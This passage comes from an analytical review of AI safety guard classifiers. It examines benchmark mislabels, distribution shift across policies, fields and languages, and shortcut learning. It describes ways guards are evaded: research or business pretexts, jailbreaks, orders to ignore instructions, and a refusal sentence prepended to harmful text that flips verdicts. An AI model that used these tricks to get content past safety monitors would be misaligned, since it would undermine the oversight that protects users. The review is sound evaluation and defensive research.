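|---|---|---|
| Mislabel: the benchmark is wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| Genuine error: HaloGuard is wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
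| Controversial: the constitution doesn't settle it | 41 | 2.9% |

The developers judged 77% of the apparent misses (prompts that HaloGuard passed but the benchmark labeled harmful) to be mislabels, compared with only 3% of the apparent false alarms (prompts that HaloGuard flagged but the benchmark labeled safe). Together with the totals, these percentages imply roughly 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

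The developers accept nearly all of their false alarms as genuine errors, which counts in their favour. Their examples of wrong labels are also mostly convincing. They include requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men and a plan for world domination, all of which the benchmarks label as harmful. Avinash and colleagues found the same tendency when they relabelled their text data, which included ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. This is some independent evidence that public datasets label too much as harmful.

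HaloGuard's developers wrote its constitution, trained the guard to follow it, and then used the same constitution to decide whether the guard or the benchmark was right. A prompt that the constitution permits therefore counts as mislabeled if the benchmark forbids it. ToxicChat, for instance, has its own definition of harm, and a joke about men could break a policy against gender stereotypes. One example asks in Spanish how to "stalk" photos on Facebook. The developers call it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a harassment policy might reasonably forbid it. Items like these show that two policies differ, not that an annotator made a mistake.

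*HaloGuard 1.0* does not identify the reviewers or mention hiding HaloGuard's verdict from them. Reviewers who saw the verdict could easily have sided with the guard in doubtful cases.

The developers also reviewed only failures, so they missed any wrong label that matched a wrong verdict, which looks like a success. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate classifier and 10% wrong labels, a test of 1,000 items would produce 140 apparent failures, 95 from wrong labels and 45 from the classifier. A perfect review of those failures would raise the score from 86% to 95.5%, slightly above the truth, because it would miss the 5 items on which both are wrong. This bias is small when the errors are independent but grows if the guard and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

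The developers report that correcting the labels they considered wrong raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and lowered its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They call the new figures conservative because they reviewed only some of the failures. In one of the two rounds, they reviewed 74% of the misses and 63% of the false alarms.

The fall in the false positive rate after correction, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is harder to explain, because the developers still counted almost every false alarm. They attribute the fall to relabeling some "harmful" prompts as "safe", which increases the rate's denominator, the number of safe prompts. That would require about 30% more safe prompts. HaloGuard missed fewer than one in ten harmful prompts, so even if every miss were relabeled "safe", the test would need more than three harmful prompts for each safe one to produce that increase. WildGuardTest has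 more safe prompts than harmful ones, and ToxicChat has far more. Averaging the rates over benchmarks might account for some of the difference, but the developers don't show the calculation.

A fairer audit would mix HaloGuard's failures with randomly chosen successes and hide its verdicts from outside reviewers, who would judge each item under both the benchmark's own policy and HaloGuard's constitution. This would separate labels that are wrong under the benchmark's policy from those that conflict only with the constitution. Changing the second kind makes the benchmark a test of HaloGuard's rules. The audit would also have to rescore the other guards with the same corrections. HaloGuard's developers publish corrected scores only for their own models, so their 95.3 isn't comparable with PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0, which is based on the uncorrected labels.

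## Tests on unfamiliar prompts, policies, fields and languages

Even a benchmark with perfect labels can mislead if its prompts resemble a guard's training data and real users' messages don't. Researchers call a difference between training data and later data distribution shift. Four kinds matter for guard models:

- **New wording.** A user asks for a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar way, for example as a question for a thesis.
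- **A new policy.** The same text falls under different rules. A children's games platform may forbid a link to an outside chat app that most services would allow.
- **A specialist field.** The harm is visible only to someone who knows the subject. In finance, a "haircut" is a cut in the value a lender assigns to an asset, so a request for ways to hide haircuts is a request for help with deception.
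- **Another language.** The guard has to understand the language, and often local customs as well.

New wording, fields and languages usually change the text without changing its correct label, but a new policy can change the correct label of a familiar text. Each kind of shift requires different knowledge, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. WildGuard's F1 is about 89 on prompts from WildGuardTest, 84.4 on the finance, medical and legal prompts in *ExpGuard*, and 15.1 on responses judged by Roblox's rules.

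### Ten guards on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary messages, and Young created the other 145 for the study.

Most of the new prompts gave a professional reason for asking. In 47 the user claimed to be doing research, and in 28 the user gave a business purpose such as security testing. The rest included emotional appeals, direct orders to ignore instructions and fictional scenarios. Expert annotators labelled 135 of the new prompts as ones to refuse and 10 as ones to allow, with a kappa of 0.89.

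The paper's headline figure, a fall of 57.2 percentage points on new prompts, is for one model, Qwen3Guard-8B. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a relative fall of 63%. The average fall was 32 points across the nine guards with separate results for public and new prompts. For the tenth, a community version of Llama Guard 7B, the paper reports only an overall accuracy of 38.0%.

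Accuracy exaggerates many of these falls because it counts harmless prompts that a guard correctly allows, and these made up about 38% of the public prompts but only 7% of the new ones. A guard that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of nearly 32 points with no change in its behaviour.

The last column of the table removes this effect by estimating how far each guard's detection rate for harmful prompts fell. The estimate combines the accuracies with the number of prompts in each category. The paper doesn't report results separately for the ten harmless new prompts, so each range covers every possibility from none right to all ten. A negative number means the guard caught a larger share of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones.

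| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall, points | Estimated fall in harmful prompts caught, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
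| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Qwen3Guard's fall is real. Llama Guard 3 8B's mostly disappears, since it caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in either set.

Young recommends considering Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for real deployments because its accuracy fell least. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its accuracy had less room to fall. It also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in about 11% of its outputs, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in about 14%. When asked for a sample fake news article, for example, the Granite model wrote one claiming that coffee causes immortality. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational outputs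 and checked only a sample by hand. Software that uses a guard model needs a rule for handling outputs that aren't verdicts.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

Young suggests that benchmark contamination may explain the falls, meaning that some guards had seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible because the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, and *ExpGuard*'s developers trained on prompts from the same collection. But this doesn't show that Qwen3Guard's developers did, and Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination.

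The new prompts also differ from the public ones in ways that would lower scores even without contamination. Many contain no clearly harmful request. One is a defensive question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for a late refund. A shop might want its chatbot to resist that appeal, but a typical list of harms wouldn't include it. The "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. By Young's labels, 88.9% of the guards' answers on boundary cases were wrong, nearly always because they allowed a prompt marked for refusal.

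Despite the high kappa, the annotators' standard may not match the policies the guards had learned, so a guard that answers "allow" to some of these prompts may be correct under its own policy.

Error rates by category also fit this explanation. Across all ten guards, error rates were 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts state their aim openly, and about 55% to 57% on the two jailbreak collections. They rose to 77% on the research-framed prompts and 97% on the business ones. If training on public material were the main cause, most guards should have made fewer errors on the widely circulated jailbreaks.

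Differences in difficulty and policy therefore probably explain much of the fall, though contamination may have added to it, especially for Qwen3Guard. Two further tests could separate the causes. Researchers could reword the public prompts while keeping the intent of each request equally obvious. A guard that had memorised the originals would do worse on the reworded prompts. Researchers could also ask outside reviewers to label the new prompts under each guard's own policy.

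The instructions given to the guards are another possible cause, but not for Qwen3Guard. When Young tried seven instruction templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so its results depend heavily on the template.

### A company's own policy

Roblox runs a games platform with many young users, and its policy covers many things that general guards don't, such as political figures, requests for donations and attempts to move users to other services. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (December 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, an 8-billion-parameter guard meant to adapt to policies it wasn't trained on.

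About 45% of its 384,233 training examples came from a synthetic pipeline, and the rest came from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. The pipeline had three stages:

1. A language model read the Roblox policy and wrote scenarios designed to make a chatbot break it.
2. Three other models wrote responses, including one modified to stop it refusing.
3. Further models labelled each exchange. The team calibrated these judges against GPT-4o, which had an F1 of 85.6 and a false positive rate of 9.3% against labels from human experts.

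DeepSeek-R1 then wrote rationales, short explanations of the labels, for about two-thirds of the whole training set.

Roblox staff built RobloxGuard-Eval by manually attacking a language model. Three policy experts then labelled each of the 2,872 exchanges, and at least two had to agree on each label. Roblox Guard scored the highest F1, 79.6, followed by GPT-4o with 66.3 and ShieldGemma with 55.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5.

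The Roblox team also retrained the guard without the synthetic data and without the rationales. The table gives F1 in per cent on some of the tests.

| Test | Full guard | Without synthetic data | Without rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobloxGuard-Eval | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.3 | 49.2 | 67.0 |
| XSTest, prompts | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 80.6 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
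| Aegis 2.0, responses | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.6 |

Removing the synthetic data lowered the score on RobloxGuard-Eval by 59 points. It also removed 45% of the training examples, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Formatting problems may also have contributed, because the version without synthetic data produced no usable output on HarmBench. The rationales improved results on ten of the thirteen tests and worsened them on the other three, including RobloxGuard-Eval.

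RobloxGuard-Eval shows that a guard can learn a written policy from generated examples and then apply it to attacks written by people. It doesn't test the full guard on a new policy, because the synthetic prompts were generated from the same policy that the experts used for labelling. The version without synthetic data is closer to such a test, because it received Roblox's categories with each item but had trained only on other taxonomies. It scored 20.3. Ghosh and colleagues' new-category test for Aegis 2.0 had a similar weakness, since some of its "new" categories overlapped with the training taxonomy.

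The full Roblox Guard model scored below Llama Guard 3 (79.4) and ShieldGemma (82.1) on OpenAI's moderation set, which follows a policy the model hadn't trained on. On ToxicChat, it had the highest score in the comparison, 79.1.

RobloxGuard-Eval also provides little evidence of how well guards apply some of the platform's most distinctive rules. Eight categories, including advertising, donations and paid random items, have fewer than ten examples each and only 33 in total. A guard could get all 33 wrong with little effect on its overall score.

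Other developers now build guards that apply whatever policy they are given. *UniGuard* (2026) uses two such guards, PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, as baselines. A fair test of such a guard needs a policy that was not used in its training and labels from people who know how to apply that policy.

### Finance, medicine and law

*ExpGuard*, from KakaoBank and the Korean university KAIST, built its specialist data from technical terms. Software collected terms from Wikipedia pages on finance, medicine and law, and GPT-4o removed those unlikely to come up in a harmful request. Three annotators then voted on the rest, leaving 2,646 terms.

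GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts about each term, using a summary of the term's Wikipedia article. For harmless prompts, ExpGuard's developers turned Wikipedia articles into questions. An older model wrote answers that complied, and a newer one wrote refusals. Three models from different companies then labelled every item, and the developers kept it only if at least two assigned exactly the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialist items. GuardZoo's developers sent items without such agreement to people, but ExpGuard's discarded them, so the data contains fewer borderline cases than real traffic.

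The training set has 19,907 specialist items and 36,746 general ones. The test set has 2,275 specialist items. Experts checked only the 964 finance items among these, although the paper describes all 2,275 as annotated by experts. The experts were several of the authors, who have worked in banking, and they corrected the models' labels. Their labels matched the models' with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. This supports the finance labels but is weaker evidence for the medical and legal ones, where the models could have made mistakes that bankers would not notice.

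The labels can also be debatable. In one published example, the dataset marks a question about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit) as harmful, although the explanation says the practice isn't always illegal. The correct label depends on whether the policy forbids breaking a bookmaker's terms, and a financial expert can't settle that alone.

The table gives F1 in per cent on the specialist test.

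| Guard | Finance, prompts | All prompts | Finance, responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 84.8 | 82.9 | 91.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 17.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The paper emphasises ExpGuard's gains over WildGuard of 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on responses. On responses, though, ExpGuard beat the strongest general guard, Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, by only 5.5 points. ExpGuard also had an advantage over every other guard because the same pipeline produced its training data and the test items.

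In an ablation without the specialist training data, ExpGuard's F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. Its F1 on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. The specialist data therefore helped the guard recognise harmful prompts but did little for its classification of responses, perhaps because a detailed response makes the harm easier to see.

Removing the human-written general data had the opposite effect. The score on specialist prompts changed by no more than 0.1 points, but the average on public response benchmarks fell from 78.5 to 73.9.

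Despite its knowledge of specialist fields, ExpGuard caught only slightly more specialist prompts rewritten as jailbreaks than WildGuard did. The team then added 270 specialist jailbreaks to the training data. The retrained guard beat every other guard in the test, though one of the test's four attack methods had also produced the added jailbreaks.

### Translated training data

Guard models are now said to cover many languages, but much of their training data was originally in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites PolyGuard (17 languages) and Qwen3Guard (119), and notes that such multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation.

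*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) applies this approach to 132 languages. The team used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 model-written responses into every language, which produced about 5 million pairs. They trained a small translation model on a million of these pairs. This model translates non-English messages into English, and a 3-billion-parameter guard judges the translations.

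To test X-Guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan had 500 responses translated into all 132 languages. The guard classified 97.2% of the English originals correctly, but only 70.4% of the whole multilingual set. Since the guard and the underlying content were the same, nearly all of the loss must come from translation. Google's service translated each test item from English into another language, and X-Guard's own model translated it back. The researchers traced the low scores in several languages to X-Guard's translation model, which originally covered about 50 languages.

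X-Guard didn't always score higher in more widely spoken languages. It scored 85.0% in Hindi and 81.0% in Thai, above Llama Guard 3 8B in both, but 70.4% in French, where Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2%.

Better translation would help X-Guard, but a translated test can't show how a guard handles messages people wrote in their own language. Such messages contain slang and references to local disputes that rarely appear in translations of English datasets. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge this limit. *CREST* (2025), which describes another guard trained on translations, and *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, raise the same concern.

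*HaloGuard 1.0* specified which script, level of politeness and kinds of loanword the translating model should use in each language, to try to make the translations more natural. It also held back up to 70% of the data for testing in low-resource languages, compared with 10% in major languages. This gives a larger test where guards are weakest but leaves less data for training.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined the gap between a prompt's safety results in English and in another language. The average gap was 0.582 for badly translated prompts and 0.125 for well-translated ones, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. This can happen if bad translations are uncommon. Native speakers then read 30 perfectly translated prompts with some of the largest gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as wording that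 seemed less threatening in their culture. These were extreme cases, so 12 in 30 isn't an estimate for prompts in general.

Older findings about weaker safeguards in some languages may also be out of date for newer models. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that bypassed a leading chat model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, a similar test, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap between languages had largely closed. Both studies tested chat models, though, and a small guard may know far fewer languages than the model it protects.

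### Prompts from people who know the region

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compared translated and locally written material in seven Southeast Asian languages, with an English version of every item. Their benchmark has three parts:

- General prompts and responses from existing English datasets, which people corrected after machine translation.
- Safe and unsafe prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics.
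- Requests for content about things people shouldn't do in a particular country. The team made these from templates, and four annotators labelled each one.

The table gives AUPRC, multiplied by 100, for three guards on prompts.

| Guard | General: English | General: local | Written by native speakers: English | Written by native speakers: local | Local taboos: English | Local taboos: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
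| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |

Over all 20 models, switching from English to a local language lowered scores by 5 to 6 points in each part. The change of subject seems to matter more. In English, Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 on general prompts but only 56.7 on the taboo requests, a gap that translation can't close.

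But the prompts that native speakers wrote were among the easiest, so human authorship alone doesn't make a test hard. These writers produced clearly safe and clearly unsafe prompts, while the annotators often disagreed about the taboo requests, such as whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The team labelled such items "sensitive" and counted sensitive prompts as safe. This leaves fewer harmful items in the taboo part, which lowers AUPRC even for an equally good guard. Some of the 37-point difference therefore comes from the metric.

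Tasawong's team then generated training data for the region without translating an English dataset. As Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues describe in *SEA-Guard* (2026), a language model trained for Southeast Asia wrote prompts from a specified country, topic, language and type of person. Another step labelled each item ten times, using five levels of harm from 0 to 1, and averaged the results:

h = Σ (severity of level × share of the ten labels at that level)

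A score below 0.33 meant safe, one above 0.66 meant harmful, and anything between meant sensitive. For example, six labels of 0.5 and four of 0.75 would give a score of 0.6, so the item would count as sensitive.

The finished set has 870,000 items per language. To check it, 32 native speakers read 100 items each. They judged about 92% of the labels correct and 8% of the items poor in both writing and label. Most of the poor items were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English. If the readers were spread evenly over the eight languages, at least about a third of the Burmese sample was poor.

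The largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on responses in the cultural tests. ShieldGemma, the best earlier guard on prompts, scored 75.1 and 55.2. SEA-Guard's scores differed by less than a point between languages. These results are good evidence that generated data can improve performance on human-checked tests, although the same team made both the benchmark and the guard. They don't show how much better such data is than translated data, because X-Guard and SEA-Guard used different base models, amounts of data and tests. A proper comparison would require training one version of a guard on translated text, another on the same amount of locally specified text, and a third on text by native speakers.

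### Where scores stand in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares recent guards on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Nvidia was a partner in the project, and the comparison includes four families of Nvidia guards. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently, and it publishes the instructions it gave every model. The main score is the average F1 over the three datasets. Artificial Analysis names no single best guard, because some catch more harm and others raise fewer false alarms.

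The same average is easy to work out from the tables in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* and *ExpGuard*.

| Guard | Average from Roblox's table | Average from ExpGuard's table |
|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 86.5 | – |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.0 | – |
| WildGuard | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| ExpGuard | – | 84.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 83.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | – |
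| Llama Guard 3 | 69.8 | 73.0 |

Good guards score in the mid-80s on these tests, and WildGuard, from 2024, nearly matches the newer guards. ToxicChat is the hardest of the three. HaloGuard's 4B model scores higher on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, but its developers report no XSTest result.

ShieldGemma's two averages differ by 17 points. The tables list different model sizes, but the guard's performance also depends on the policy and instructions it receives, as Young's template test showed for the 2B version. Artificial Analysis also had to write a policy for it. A difference of two or three points between guards from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

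All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, and none was designed to test guards on a new policy, a specialist field or another language. Developers can also train on data closely related to the test items, as Roblox did with WildGuardMix. Artificial Analysis itself wants future tests to check whether guards can follow a policy given at run time.

### What generated data could and couldn't supply

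More generated data clearly narrowed the gaps for Roblox's written policy and for specialist prompts, and probably for Southeast Asian languages. In each case, the developers could tell a generator which rules, technical terms or local topics were missing. Translation widened coverage with less effort, but X-Guard's losses show how uneven that coverage can be.

People who knew the field or region did work that synthetic data generation couldn't replace. Roblox's experts decided how its rules applied to new cases, and Burmese speakers found faulty text that the automatic checks had passed. ExpGuard's medical and legal labels still need expert review. The gap on Young's new prompts remains, and generating more examples won't close it until someone decides which of those prompts a guard should block.

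## Tests for superficial cues learned from training data

A classifier can learn to rely on any feature that separates its training examples, even one that doesn't determine whether a response is harmful. For example, if a certain phrase is common in the harmless training responses and rare in the harmful ones, it predicts the label in that training set, even though adding it to a harmful response wouldn't make the response harmless. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A guard that relies on this phrase can do well on a test set built like its training set and still fail when the phrase appears alongside harmful content.

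Suppose a refusal phrase appears in 60% of safe responses and 3% of harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the phrase multiplies the odds that a response is safe by 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. On a logarithmic scale, independent pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds of safe = log-odds from the rest of the response + ln 20

A classifier that treats the phrase as independent evidence lowers the log-odds of harm by ln 20, or about 3.0, whatever else the response contains. If the chance of harm would be 90% without the phrase, the phrase lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:20, a 31% chance, so a guard with a 50% threshold lets the response through. It also lets through any other response with the phrase that would otherwise have scored below about 95%.

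This adjustment works for ordinary refusals but fails when a response refuses in one sentence and gives the forbidden content in the next. A guard could learn to treat that combination as harmful, but only if its training set includes relevant examples.

### Refusals in harmful responses

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for that combination in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train was used to train GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

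| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

In GR-Train, refusals make up 87% of the harmless responses and 0.55% of the harmful ones. The ratio is about 158, which gives a shift of 5.1, well above the 3.0 in the invented example. In WildGuardMix, none of the harmful responses is a refusal, so the shift has no upper limit.

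WildGuardMix contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, one refusing and one complying, which helps explain this. The most obvious difference between the two responses is the refusal, which is easier to recognise than harm.

To test whether guards had learned this cue, Feng and colleagues added each of three refusal sentences separately to harmful responses, changing nothing else. They counted a failure if the guard had flagged the original response but passed it with at least one of the three sentences. As controls, they added three sentences that don't refuse: one that introduces an answer, one that mentions safety in general terms and one that states an unrelated fact. If adding any text could cause these failures, the controls would cause as many as the refusals.

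The researchers tested nine guards on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest and 394 from the Aegis 2.0 test set, and seven of them on another 1,733 from BeaverTails. The table shows the WildGuardTest results when the added sentence came at the start, as percentages of all the harmful responses.

| Guard | Caught originally | Lost with a refusal added | Lost with a control added |
|---|---|---|---|
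| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard changed its verdict on more than half of the harmful responses it had caught. It lost even more on the other two test sets, 54.8% on Aegis 2.0 and 45.2% on BeaverTails. By contrast, the two Nemotron guards, which Nvidia trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it, lost hardly more to refusals than to the controls. The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard lost about two points more to refusals, but that is only roughly six responses, too few to support a strong conclusion. The team reports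 the controls only for WildGuardTest.

The effect grew as the added text expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment of the same sentence without the refusal changed no verdicts, so individual words don't explain it. Five of the guards also give a separate refusal label, which flipped in only 19% to 66% of the cases where the harm verdict flipped. These guards often labelled a response harmless while still labelling it as complying with the request, so mistaking the whole response for a refusal doesn't fully explain the effect either.

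The guards trained on the two lopsided datasets lost the most on average, which fits the explanation, but Feng and colleagues did not retrain a guard on balanced data to confirm it. The guards also differ in base model and size, and the smaller model in a family was usually more vulnerable. The team credits the 5,200 varied refusals that Nvidia generated for Aegis 2.0 with making the Nemotron guards resistant. But Nvidia labelled all of those refusals safe, so on their own they strengthen the association between refusals and the safe label. Their variety may have stopped the guards from relying on stock phrases, or something else in the Aegis data may explain the resistance.

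### Removing the cue from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues then tried to correct seven of the guards without retraining them. For each guard, they used up to 300 WildGuardMix cases in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict, along with 150 ordinary examples, to identify the internal components that carried the cue. They then permanently switched off those components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the ones they considered. The table gives averages over the seven guards, in per cent.

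| Test set | Lost to refusals, before | After | F1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.4 | 3.4 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| BeaverTails | 17.0 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 82.3 |

The correction worked about as well on BeaverTails as on WildGuardTest, even though the data used to fit it came from the same project as WildGuardTest and included nothing from BeaverTails. It also worked when the refusal came later in the response, although every fitting example began with the refusal. But all these tests used the same three refusal sentences as the fitting data, so they don't show whether the correction works for other ways of refusing.

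The correction also increased false alarms, which F1 does not show separately. On WildGuardTest, it raised the recall of Llama Guard 3 1B from 64.2% to 77.3%, but F1 fell from 66.8 to 65.3. Those figures imply that false alarms about doubled, from roughly 79 to 168 out of 1,406 harmless responses. WildGuard's false alarms rose from about 29 to 47. A guard that flags more responses overall is harder to push towards "safe", so part of the improvement may come from the guards becoming stricter overall. Comparing the corrected guards with the original guards set to a lower flagging threshold would show how much.

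### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Superficial cues also cause guards to flag harmless prompts that contain an alarming word or resemble a jailbreak. Researchers usually test for this with XSTest and OR-Bench, which were originally designed to detect chat models that refuse too often.

XSTest has 250 hand-written harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts written as contrasts to them, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). OR-Bench also collects harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and adds about 600 toxic ones as a control. Both tests need harmful prompts because a guard that never flagged anything would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

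In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) tested six guards on XSTest and OR-Bench. The table covers five of the guards. The counts of flagged harmless prompts are estimates, calculated from the published precision and recall using the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest and the 683 the team used from OR-Bench.

| Guard | XSTest: harmful caught | XSTest: harmless flagged, of 250 | OR-Bench: harmful caught | OR-Bench: harmless flagged |
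|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 91.5% | 3 | 99.2% | 1,020 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0% | 7 | 81.8% | 212 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 92.5% | 38 | 94.2% | 752 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.5% | 49 | 59.7% | 366 |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 89.0% | 76 | 98.0% | 1,065 |

WildGuard has the fewest false alarms on XSTest and nearly the most on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues trace this to its synthetic training data, in which harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. They listed the 100 words most closely associated with each label, "safe" or "harmful", in that data and measured how often those words appear in each test. XSTest's harmless prompts contain about as many "safe" words as WildGuard's harmless training prompts do. OR-Bench's harmless prompts contain twice as many "harmful" words as "safe" ones.

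This can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest's harmful prompts are also full of "safe" words, and WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. OR-Bench may also contain more prompts that policies treat differently. One prompt, which the team presents as safe but wrongly flagged, asks for a social media campaign that discusses obesity and describes overweight people. A policy against body shaming might reasonably treat that as borderline.

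Two experiments on WildGuard and NemoGuard, Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 guard, provide more direct evidence. In the first, both guards generally flagged more meaningless strings of "harmful" words as the strings grew longer, which didn't happen with random words. The second added "safe" words to OR-Bench's 683 harmful prompts, which raised the number that WildGuard missed from about 5 to 20 and the number that NemoGuard missed from about 40 to 135. Both guards therefore respond to vocabulary, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the altered prompts.

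Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the effect of vocabulary from WildGuard's scores. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so WildGuard's score on the shuffled prompt estimates the vocabulary's contribution. Subtracting the contribution of "harmful" words raised average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because these words carry some real information about harm.

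### Results for newer guards

XSTest has become fairly easy. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reported an F1 of 95.6 for Arbiter, a guard that writes out its reasoning, compared with the 94.8 that Tasawong and colleagues found for WildGuard, a guard from 2024. Arbiter's F1 is higher because it missed about 6 harmful prompts, while WildGuard missed 17. But WildGuard did better on false positives, the error that XSTest was designed to measure. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 250 safe prompts, while Arbiter flagged 12 (4.8%). *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reported an F1 of 92.9 for a small guard also trained on WildGuardMix.

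XSTest has also become a source of training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 20,963 records under XSTest's name among the material that shaped its training set. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so most of these records must be variants. A good XSTest score would therefore be weak evidence that HaloGuard doesn't rely on superficial cues.

Harmless prompts that resemble attacks still cause false alarms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than Arbiter but flagged 9.1% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style prompts. The tested version was trained on WildGuardMix, which contains about as many disguised harmless prompts as disguised harmful ones, so balanced examples hadn't removed the problem.

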